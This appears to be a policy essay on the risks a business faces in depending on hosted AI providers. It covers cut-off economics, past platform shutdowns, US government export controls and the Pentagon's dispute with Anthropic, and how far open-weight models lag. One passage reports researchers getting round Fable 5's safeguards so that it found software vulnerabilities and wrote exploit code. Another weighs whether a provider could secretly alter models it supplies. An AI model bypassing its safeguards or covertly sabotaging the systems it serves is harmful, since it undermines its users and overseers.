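Economists use the term hold-up for when one party extracts better terms from another that has already invested in their relationship. Before the translation agency chooses a provider, several compete for its business, and none can charge much more than the others. The agency then writes instructions for one model, tests them, connects its software and trains its staff. If moving all this to an equally good rival would cost $20,000, the provider can add up to $20,000 in charges before switching becomes cheaper for the agency. It could also demand tighter restrictions or the right to keep more data. The threat of losing access may be enough to win such terms, as OpenAI got new terms without ever cutting Cursor off.

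An ordinary supplier has a strong reason not to carry out such a threat, because it would lose the customer's payments. A supplier with a rival product can win some of that money back. Suppose it earns a profit of w for each person it serves through the customer, and r for each person who uses its own product. If it cuts the customer off and a share d of those people move to its own product, it gains when:

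d × r > w

If w is $4 a month and r is $12, the cut-off is profitable if more than a third of the users move. For a supplier with no rival product, r is zero and the cut-off is never profitable. Scarce computing capacity makes a cut-off more attractive because the supplier can use the freed chips to serve other customers, so both of Kaplan's reasons for cutting off Windsurf increased the incentive to do it.

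The calculation leaves out the supplier's reputation. Other firms that saw OpenAI drop Cursor might hesitate to build on OpenAI, which could then lose more than it gained from Codex. Competitors also limit the harm to the customer, as Anthropic did by offering Cursor more capacity. IDC noted that Anthropic had treated Windsurf differently, and suggested that the change was due to Anthropic's access to computing from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner. A small translation agency has nothing comparable to offer Anthropic.

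Cursor had been trying to escape this kind of dependence. Before the purchase, the investor Tomasz Tunguz observed that Cursor relied on competitors for its models, which squeezed its profit margins. Cursor said that joining SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger models of its own. The purchase was meant to make Cursor less dependent on OpenAI, but it also allowed OpenAI to cancel.

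### The cost of too little notice

For a customer, the cost of a cut-off depends largely on whether it can switch before the service ends:

cost = M + L × (S − N)

M is the cost of moving to another model, L is the loss per day without service, S is the number of days needed to switch, and N is the number of days of notice. If N is larger than S, the second term is zero.

Suppose the agency needs 45 days to choose another model, rewrite its instructions, test the results and satisfy its clients. It would spend $20,000 on the move and lose $3,000 for each day without a model. The last column assumes a 2% chance of a cut-off each year.

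| Notice | Days without service | Cost of a cut-off | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | $155,000 | $3,100 |
| 6 days, about what Windsurf got | 39 | $137,000 | $2,740 |
| 30 days, as in Anthropic's business terms for ending a contract without cause | 15 | $65,000 | $1,300 |
| 76 days, as in Cursor's case | 0 | $20,000 | $400 |

Moving from 6 days' notice to 30 would be worth $1,440 a year to the agency, which is a reasonable limit on what it should pay for the longer notice. It could instead keep a second model tested and ready. If that reduced S from 45 days to 10, a cut-off with 6 days' notice would cost $32,000 instead of $137,000. The saving averages $2,100 a year at a 2% risk and $10,500 at a 10% risk. An agency that would go bankrupt from a $137,000 loss should be willing to pay more than these averages.

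Some preparation takes very little effort. Popular AI notes that a firm can easily move instructions, tests and source code between providers if it keeps them in its own files, but not a provider's stored memory of past work or automations built on its platform. The agency's private test passages, which it already needs to detect changes in the model, would also shorten the search for a replacement.

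Only notice that reaches the user counts. If the agency gets its model through another firm's translation software, the provider will warn that firm, under a contract the agency has never read. Cursor's customers were in this position, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Europe's switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but do not protect them when the provider withdraws.

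The 2% is the weakest number in the example, because no provider publishes how often it drops business customers. The agency could ask similar firms whether they have ever lost service. If 60 firms had each used a provider for two years without a cut-off, that would be 120 years of combined experience. A common statistical rule divides 3 by that number to give an upper limit, here 2.5% a year, with 95% confidence. The rule assumes that cut-offs happen independently. If the provider could leave a whole country or industry at once, the 60 firms' records would provide much less evidence.

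An average also hides sudden changes in risk. Cursor's risk of losing access jumped when SpaceX agreed to buy the company, even though it had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. The agency should therefore raise its estimate if it gets a new owner, loses early access to new models that its competitors get, or begins to use far more computing than its plan was priced for, or if the provider starts selling translation. It should also check for a change-of-control clause before accepting an offer from a buyer.

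### Rationing the best models

A provider can keep serving a customer while giving others something better. Anthropic distributes Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, a programme for companies it trusts, and OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners before the public, at the government's request, according to Tunguz. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to the newer Mythos 5.2.

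How much a customer loses without access to Mythos depends on its work. Mythos differs from the public Fable mainly in having fewer safeguards, so the agency should find the two almost equally good for translating contracts. But the difference could determine whether a small security firm that Anthropic has not approved finds a flaw in a client's software before an attacker does.

Internal models can create a wider gap between providers and outsiders, because outsiders get no version of them. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

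A lasting gap matters even if every customer keeps their current service, because much work is competitive. A hosted model may help a law firm write better arguments than it could last year, but the firm will still lose cases if its opponent has a much better model. The same applies to investors, to companies racing for a patent, and to the agency if its provider starts selling translations made with an internal model.

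The size of the advantage depends on the delay and on the pace of progress. If the useful ability of the best models doubles every T months, insiders who are g months ahead have an advantage of:

2^(g/T)

If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes the insiders' model about 1.4 times as capable as the one customers use, and a twelve-month lead makes it four times as capable. The same lead is worth more when progress is faster. It may also grow, since insiders can use the better model to build the next one while customers pay for access to the older one. Outsiders can't properly check a company's claims about the danger or usefulness of a model they have never used.

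Some delay is worthwhile. Developers need time to test a model, and a few months of restricted access can let defenders repair software before attackers get the same tool. These reasons apply to particular dangers and weaken once the repairs are done. They do little to justify a company using a withheld model for ordinary commercial work in competition with its customers. Outsiders could better judge whether a delay was justified if developers published when their staff first used each model, when customers got it, and what the staff used it for in between.

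## What earlier internet platforms did to those who depended on them

Companies have sold access to language models for only a few years, too short a time to show how providers treat customers who have come to depend on them. Social networks, cloud hosts, payment firms and code-sharing sites have a longer record. In the best-known cases where they cut off access, they did so for profit, under public pressure, or because a government wanted them to.

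| Case | Notice | What replaced the service | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Vine, 2013 | None | Nothing equivalent | Never |
| Facebook and apps using friends' data, 2014 | One year | A narrower service from Facebook | Available at once |
| Twitter and outside apps, 2023 | None | Twitter's own app | At once for users, never for the developers |
| Twitter and researchers, 2023 | About a week, followed by delays | Expensive paid access, other platforms, requests under EU law | Still incomplete in 2025 |
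| Reddit and Apollo, 2023 | 30 days | Reddit's own app | At once for users, never for Apollo |
| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Less than two days | A smaller host | About five weeks |
| Payment firms and WikiLeaks, 2010 | None reported | Indirect donations, then card payments again | More than two years for cards |
| GitHub and users in Iran, 2019 | None reported | The same service, under a US licence | About 18 months |

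### Closures for profit

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007 and began sharing data with separate apps and websites in 2010. One tool let a new user of a chess app, for example, see which Facebook friends already played. Developers gained users, and Facebook gained data and traffic. Facebook then tightened its terms, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021), which summarises the allegations in a government lawsuit. From 2011 Facebook restricted apps that promoted rival networks. In January 2013 it barred developers from using the platform to promote any product that replicated a core Facebook service.

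That same month Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos, which let new users find their Facebook friends. The same day, a Facebook executive proposed ending this access, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it", according to Engadget's *Facebook’s internal documents show its ruthlessness* (2018). Twitter shut Vine down in 2016. It's unclear how much the cut-off contributed, because Tech.co's *5 Revelations From Facebook Documents Seized by UK Parliament* also blames Twitter's mismanagement.

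The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator that brought the lawsuit, described a steeper fall in its 2021 amended complaint. Circle, a local social network, was gaining 600,000 users per day when Facebook cut its access, and a few weeks later it was gaining almost none. Facebook claimed publicly that Circle had spammed people, but it refused to restore access even after Circle fixed the problem, because Circle still replicated one of Facebook's core functions. Circle's surge was only about four days old when Facebook noticed it, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

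The cut-offs also worried developers that still had access. After Vine lost its access, one told Facebook it was concerned about relying on a platform that could shut it down on similar grounds. Hamilton's account of domination predicts this kind of fear. The court nevertheless called Facebook's decision to cut off Vine "plainly lawful". US antitrust law generally lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with competitors, partly because forcing companies to share what they build could discourage them from building it.

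Facebook was more considerate when it changed the rules for everyone. In April 2014 it announced that apps would lose access to most data about users' friends. It gave existing apps a year to adapt and promised to support old versions of its core tools for at least two years, according to Spehar's *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* (2014). It had a good reason for the change, since people had been surprised that their friends were passing their information to apps. Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) says the later Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data through an app, proved that the change was right.

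Facebook dropped its rule against apps that replicated its core functions in December 2018, one day before a British member of parliament published internal Facebook emails about decisions to restrict such apps.

Twitter closed its platform more abruptly. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it blocked outside apps for reading Twitter, such as Tweetbot, and then changed its rules to ban them. In February it gave about a week's notice that it would end free access to its API, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. It did not announce the new prices until 29 March. Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access* put the cost at more than $40,000 a month. The most important tool researchers lost had supplied about 10 million tweets a month, according to The Japan Times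 (2023).

In April the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to such data, warned that the change endangered more than 250 projects and would end at least 76 long-term efforts, The Verge reported in *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). The coalition later surveyed 167 researchers and found that they had cancelled or halted over 100 projects or moved them to other platforms, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter*. The later figure is better evidence because it counts projects that researchers had already changed or stopped. But researchers who had lost access had more reason to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all Twitter research stopped.

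Researchers can now request data from X, formerly Twitter, under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the company can resist. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* describes one request for data to study election narratives. X demanded more documents than the law requires, then refused the request without a clear explanation.

Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, had offered a free API for years when it announced in April 2023 that it would start charging. It later set the price at 24 cents per 1,000 requests, with about 30 days' notice. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, could make 7 billion requests a month, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*, which would cost about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, proposed a compromise in emails to Reddit's chief executive,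 Steve Huffman, but Reddit kept its prices. Thousands of forums closed temporarily in protest. Apollo shut down on 30 June, and several other apps closed too.

Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* reports that Reddit said supporting busy apps was expensive, and that Huffman objected to giving valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Reddit was also preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune (2023), it exempted tools for moderators and some apps for disabled people, and said that 98% of apps would keep free access. That figure understates the effect on users, because the remaining 2% included some of the most popular apps.

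### Removal under public pressure

Parler was a social network, popular with American conservatives, that removed very few posts. It ran on computers rented from AWS. After supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, evidence emerged that some had organised on Parler. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. On 9 January, AWS told Parler that it would suspend service just before midnight the next day, citing posts that encouraged violence. Parler, which had about 15 million accounts, went offline on the night of 10 January.

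Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend service, and any breach gave it that right, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler also alleged that AWS wanted to help Twitter, but the judge found almost no evidence of this and refused to order AWS to restore service. AWS had a serious reason to act, since Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence, but AWS also decided for itself whether Parler had broken the contract.

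The translation agency should look for similar clauses, since a promise of 30 days' notice may not cover a suspension.

Parler returned on 15 February through SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles, as Turton reported in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk* (2021). But Apple and Google still kept its app out of their stores, and WISH-TV's *Parler comes back online 1 month after going dark* noted that older posts no longer seemed to be available.

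### Cut-offs that a government wanted

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 secret US diplomatic cables. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal soon stopped handling donations to it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beat the Financial Blockade* attributes this to unofficial government pressure. According to VINnews, PayPal said at the time that it had acted at the US government's behest. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue.

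DataCell, an Icelandic company that handled donations for WikiLeaks, signed contracts with two payment firms on 18 October 2010. The firms ended the contracts on 7 December, which also affected DataCell's other clients, as emptywheel's *The WikiLeaks Suit Against Visa and MasterCard* (2011) pointed out. Card payments resumed briefly in July 2011, until the Icelandic payment company Valitor realised that some of the money was for WikiLeaks.

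In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court gave Valitor 15 days to restore donation payments to WikiLeaks or pay a fine of about $6,830 a day, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland*. The ruling came more than two years after the original cut-off. In the meantime, WikiLeaks had found indirect ways to take donations, including through the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

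In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, applied US sanctions, which are published law, to users in Iran, Syria and Crimea. It blocked their paid accounts and the private repositories where they kept unpublished code. Developers were surprised to lose access to their work, according to Tech Monitor. They could regain access by making private code public, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access*, but a firm that did so would have exposed any trade secrets in the code.

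GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company was doing no more than the law required. GitHub could ask for an exception, but only the US government could grant it. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had received a US licence to restore full service in Iran. GitHub says its current policy still limits accounts in Crimea and two other occupied regions of Ukraine.

### How much the cases prove

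These cases are famous because something went wrong. Many platforms have never closed their APIs, and journalists rarely report on APIs that stay open. We can therefore use these cases to learn how a cut-off happens, but not to estimate how likely one is.

The FTC names six apps that lost access to important tools because they might compete with Facebook, and mentions several unnamed ones. Cross reported in *What to Expect on April 30* (2015) that Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps by April 2015. By this rough measure, most developers faced little risk of being treated as a rival. In an internal discussion, a Facebook manager predicted that only the top five messaging apps would ever attract attention. The risk was much higher for a fast-growing competitor. The translation agency is like most of those developers for now, but its risk would rise if it grew quickly and its provider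 began to sell translation.

A provider's usual notice period is a poor guide to how much notice a competitor will get. Facebook gave most developers a year's notice but gave Vine none. A customer that might become its provider's rival should plan for no notice.

### Comparing platforms with AI providers

AI providers have several of the same advantages over their customers that earlier platforms had. They write the terms and can change most of them, and their customers build products and habits around the service. They also compete with some of their customers. Cursor's position in 2026 resembled Vine's in 2013, because each belonged to a rival of its supplier. But Cursor got 76 days' notice and eventually a new agreement.

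Payment may help explain the difference. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit had given developers free access, so closing it cost them little direct revenue. In the earlier calculation, w, the profit from serving people through another firm's product, was close to zero or negative. Closing access could then be worthwhile even if only a few users moved to the platform's own app. Most businesses pay for hosted models by the token, so a provider usually loses money when it cuts off a customer. Flat-fee subscriptions are closer to Reddit's free API, because heavy users can cost more than they pay. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to charge subscribers extra for using outside agent software fits this pattern.

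Hosted models are also easier to replace than social networks. A user who left Reddit for another forum would not find the same people or conversations there, and no other company could give Vine a copy of Facebook's network of friendships. A translation agency needs good translations, which several competing models can provide, and it doesn't matter which model its clients use. Switching models still takes time and money, especially for a customer that relies on a provider's stored memory or automations.

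Usable open-weight models give people another alternative to hosted ones, and GitHub's customers had a similar option. GitHub sold a version of its software that firms could run on their own machines. The sanctions applied to the online service, so blocked users might have been able to use the self-run version, as Corbet noted in *GitHub starts blocking developers in countries facing US trade sanctions* (2019). Programmers who had kept copies of their code on their own computers could also keep working on it, and a downloaded model offers similar protection.

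Competition helps customers most when suppliers decide separately. Parler could return because SkySilk hosted it after AWS refused. WikiLeaks could not switch from Visa to MasterCard or PayPal, because all three had stopped serving it. An AI customer with accounts at three providers would have the same problem if one government could influence them all.

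## Finding out which governments can act through the provider

A government can stop people using a hosted model by giving an order to the provider, or to a company the provider depends on, whereas to stop them using a downloaded model it would have to find every copy. It can also order the provider to exclude certain users or change what the model will answer. Because a few providers serve most users, one order can affect millions of people, including many in other countries. The order would not be sent to the translation agency, which might never see it.

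### Tracing what the provider depends on

The agency can find out which governments have this power by checking five things.

| What to check | Where to look | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's home country | The contract, which names the company and the governing law, and ownership records | Order it to stop, restrict or change the service worldwide |
| Data centres | The provider's hosting regions and list of subcontractors | Seize machines, demand data or have the operator disconnect them |
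| Cloud and chip suppliers | The same list, and announcements of supply deals | Forbid them to supply the provider |
| Staff | Office locations and job advertisements | Question or prosecute employees, or bar foreigners from the work |
| Government contracts | Public procurement records | Cancel them, or threaten to |

The provider's home country usually matters most. Choosing a European data centre may keep the agency's documents in Europe, but an American provider is still subject to American law.

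A government can also stop a service if it commands every available supplier of something the service needs. Claude runs on computers owned by Amazon and Google, among others, and both companies are Pentagon contractors. Gates's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* quotes Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, who argued that every other commercial cloud company able to take Anthropic as a client was also a Pentagon contractor. If the Pentagon could make its contractors drop Anthropic, Claude would go offline. A ban on chip exports works more slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep running.

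The agency's backup plan can have the same weakness. Suppose that in a given year each of two American providers has a 2% chance of dropping the agency, independently of the other, and there is a 1% chance that the US government stops both. With one provider, the agency has about a 3% chance of losing service. With two, it has about a 1% chance of losing both, almost all of it due to the government. A third American provider would barely reduce that risk, but a provider under another government or a downloaded model might reduce it more.

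### How one order shut off Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the report, and on 12 June, three days after the model's release, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

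On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Reports that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June were wrong. Anthropic restored its own services first, so customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. The order named only the two newest models, so customers could use an older Claude model in the meantime.

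The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under this law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. US export rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. This may be why the order depended on nationality, even though nationality is a poor guide to who would misuse the model.

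The administration said it feared that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also worried that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

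Anthropic's tests suggested that this technique was much less serious. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the order could not restrict. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

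If Anthropic was right, the order did little to keep these abilities from attackers. The better argument for the order is that officials could not yet know whether the same trick would unlock the much stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Because the model was hosted, they could have it paused while they found out. That is a good reason for a few days of testing but a weaker one for 18 days of nationality-based controls.

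### What the government got in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless programming work more often. Users worldwide therefore got a more restrictive service after Anthropic negotiated with the US government. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

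In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Early testing by the government could well prevent harm. But the threat of new controls makes it harder for Anthropic to refuse whatever the government requests next.

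That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the government's request, without being ordered to. An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". A customer who had left Anthropic because of the shutdown would have found OpenAI's newest model restricted too.

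### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had an earlier dispute with Anthropic about who sets the terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing laws did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

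In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but not these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

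Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws.

More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with worries, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

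Anthropic sued in California over one law and in Washington over the other. The table is based on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summaries of the two cases, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's actions | |
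| 8 April | | The appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the designation and the ban on contractors | |
| 25 September | | The appeals court upholds its designation by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

A week after Lin's August ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the second law was still in force. But Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not entirely united.

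That designation still stands. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October. Even if Anthropic wins, it may not regain the Pentagon's business, because Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon choose other suppliers. MeriTalk reported that Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

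### Why the courts disagreed

The law in the California case defines the risk in terms of an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in the Washington case held that the person's motive doesn't matter, and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

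Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The technology industry group CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, shares this concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

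The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government also later discussed using Mythos for sensitive work, which would be odd if it feared sabotage. The Washington majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views.

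The Pentagon has a good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that forbids some lawful uses. The Washington majority warned that AI models with too many limits might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But this doesn't explain the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The order went well beyond choosing a supplier, and Lin was right to treat it as a punishment.

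### Could Anthropic change the Pentagon's models?

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it couldn't. Once Anthropic has given a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon test it first. Anthropic could not enforce its two bans by technical means, because they existed only in the contract.

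The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. The Washington majority raised a similar point, noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely.

Both courts have a point, because Lin was considering the copies the Pentagon already had, while the Washington majority was considering the ones it would need next. Testing can reveal many problems in a new version, though perhaps not a carefully hidden one. The same is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The risk of hidden problems is therefore a reason to test all suppliers' models and keep more than one supplier, not to single out Anthropic.

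Unlike the Pentagon, the agency has no copy of its own, so the June order could take Fable 5 away from it overnight.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can often get what they want by asking. Before the Fable 5 controls ended, the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Anthropic resisted, but a company that wants government contracts, or is about to sell shares to the public, has good reasons to agree. Customers also have less to challenge when the government makes a request than when it publishes an order.

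Two US Supreme Court decisions from 2024 address how far officials can go in pressuring companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressured insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. The court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. Lin cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a dispute over contract terms could not involve protected speech.

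*Murthy v. Missouri* shows how hard it can be for users to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, including posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. It therefore did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

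Users of a hosted model would have even more trouble proving this. If Claude began refusing to translate a certain kind of political text, the agency might suspect a government, but a new classifier or an ordinary update could have the same effect. The provider would know about any request from officials, but might not want to reveal it. Providers could at least publish a count of government requests to restrict models or users, as they already do for requests for data.

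### China's rules for AI services

The Chinese government controls model output through published rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

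The duties continue after launch. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service, and report them. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about politics and history, so a provider can't comply by refusing anything sensitive.

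These duties are set in advance and apply to all such providers, so companies know much more about what the state expects than Anthropic did on 12 June. But the rules restrict political speech, and a Chinese company has little hope of defeating its central government in court as Anthropic did in California. Foreign users of a Chinese company's own service may be subject to the same controls. If they run the company's open weights elsewhere, they avoid its monitoring and filters, but not the refusals and biases trained into the model.

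### When a government should have this power

A government may need to act through a provider when a model poses a serious danger that the provider can't or won't address. If someone found a reliable way to make a public model design biological weapons, a single order to the provider could stop the danger within hours, while relying on every user to behave responsibly would be reckless. But an order does little good if attackers can download an equally capable model.

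There is also a democratic argument that "unelected tech executives", as Hegseth called them, should not decide what the armed forces may do, and many people who dislike his methods would agree. Private companies' usage policies are a weak substitute for laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But an elected government can also use its power over a provider to punish critics, as Lin found it had done. Users abroad also have no vote, though the June order affected them just as much as Americans.

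The details of an order therefore matter a great deal. Officials could have told Anthropic to block the reported technique while they tested the model, which would have left almost all users' work unaffected. If that proved impossible, they could have suspended the model for a few days, published their reasons as far as security allowed, and required new evidence for any extension. In its first lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic won a temporary order in 17 days. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so a court that moved as fast would have shortened them by at most one day.

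## Checking whether open-weight models are a usable alternative

A downloaded model keeps working no matter what a government orders its developer to do. But the translation agency can use one in place of a hosted model only if it is affordable and good enough for the agency's work. Any downloaded model will also become outdated, so the agency needs some reason to expect that developers will keep publishing better ones.

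### How far behind open weights are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the days since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

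Other recent estimates range from three to ten months. Several come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* lists them by date.

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
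| Epoch, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka, Ergo | December 2026 | About 6 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of questions. Questions in a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and developers may train for that kind of question. On private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, the lag was about twice as long. Part of that difference may be measurement error. People who run private tests often send the questions to an independent host so that the developer never sees them, and a host's faulty or compressed version will score worse than the original model. Gao and colleagues' tests of commercial hosts suggest that such versions are not rare.

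The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so a launch-day figure understates how far behind the model will be later. Somebody who keeps a downloaded model for a year falls a further year behind.

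The gap is hard to predict. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* discussed a widely shared chart of the lag, and its title predicted when an open model would reach the frontier. On that date, Raschka's calculation still put the best open model three months behind. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and he notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

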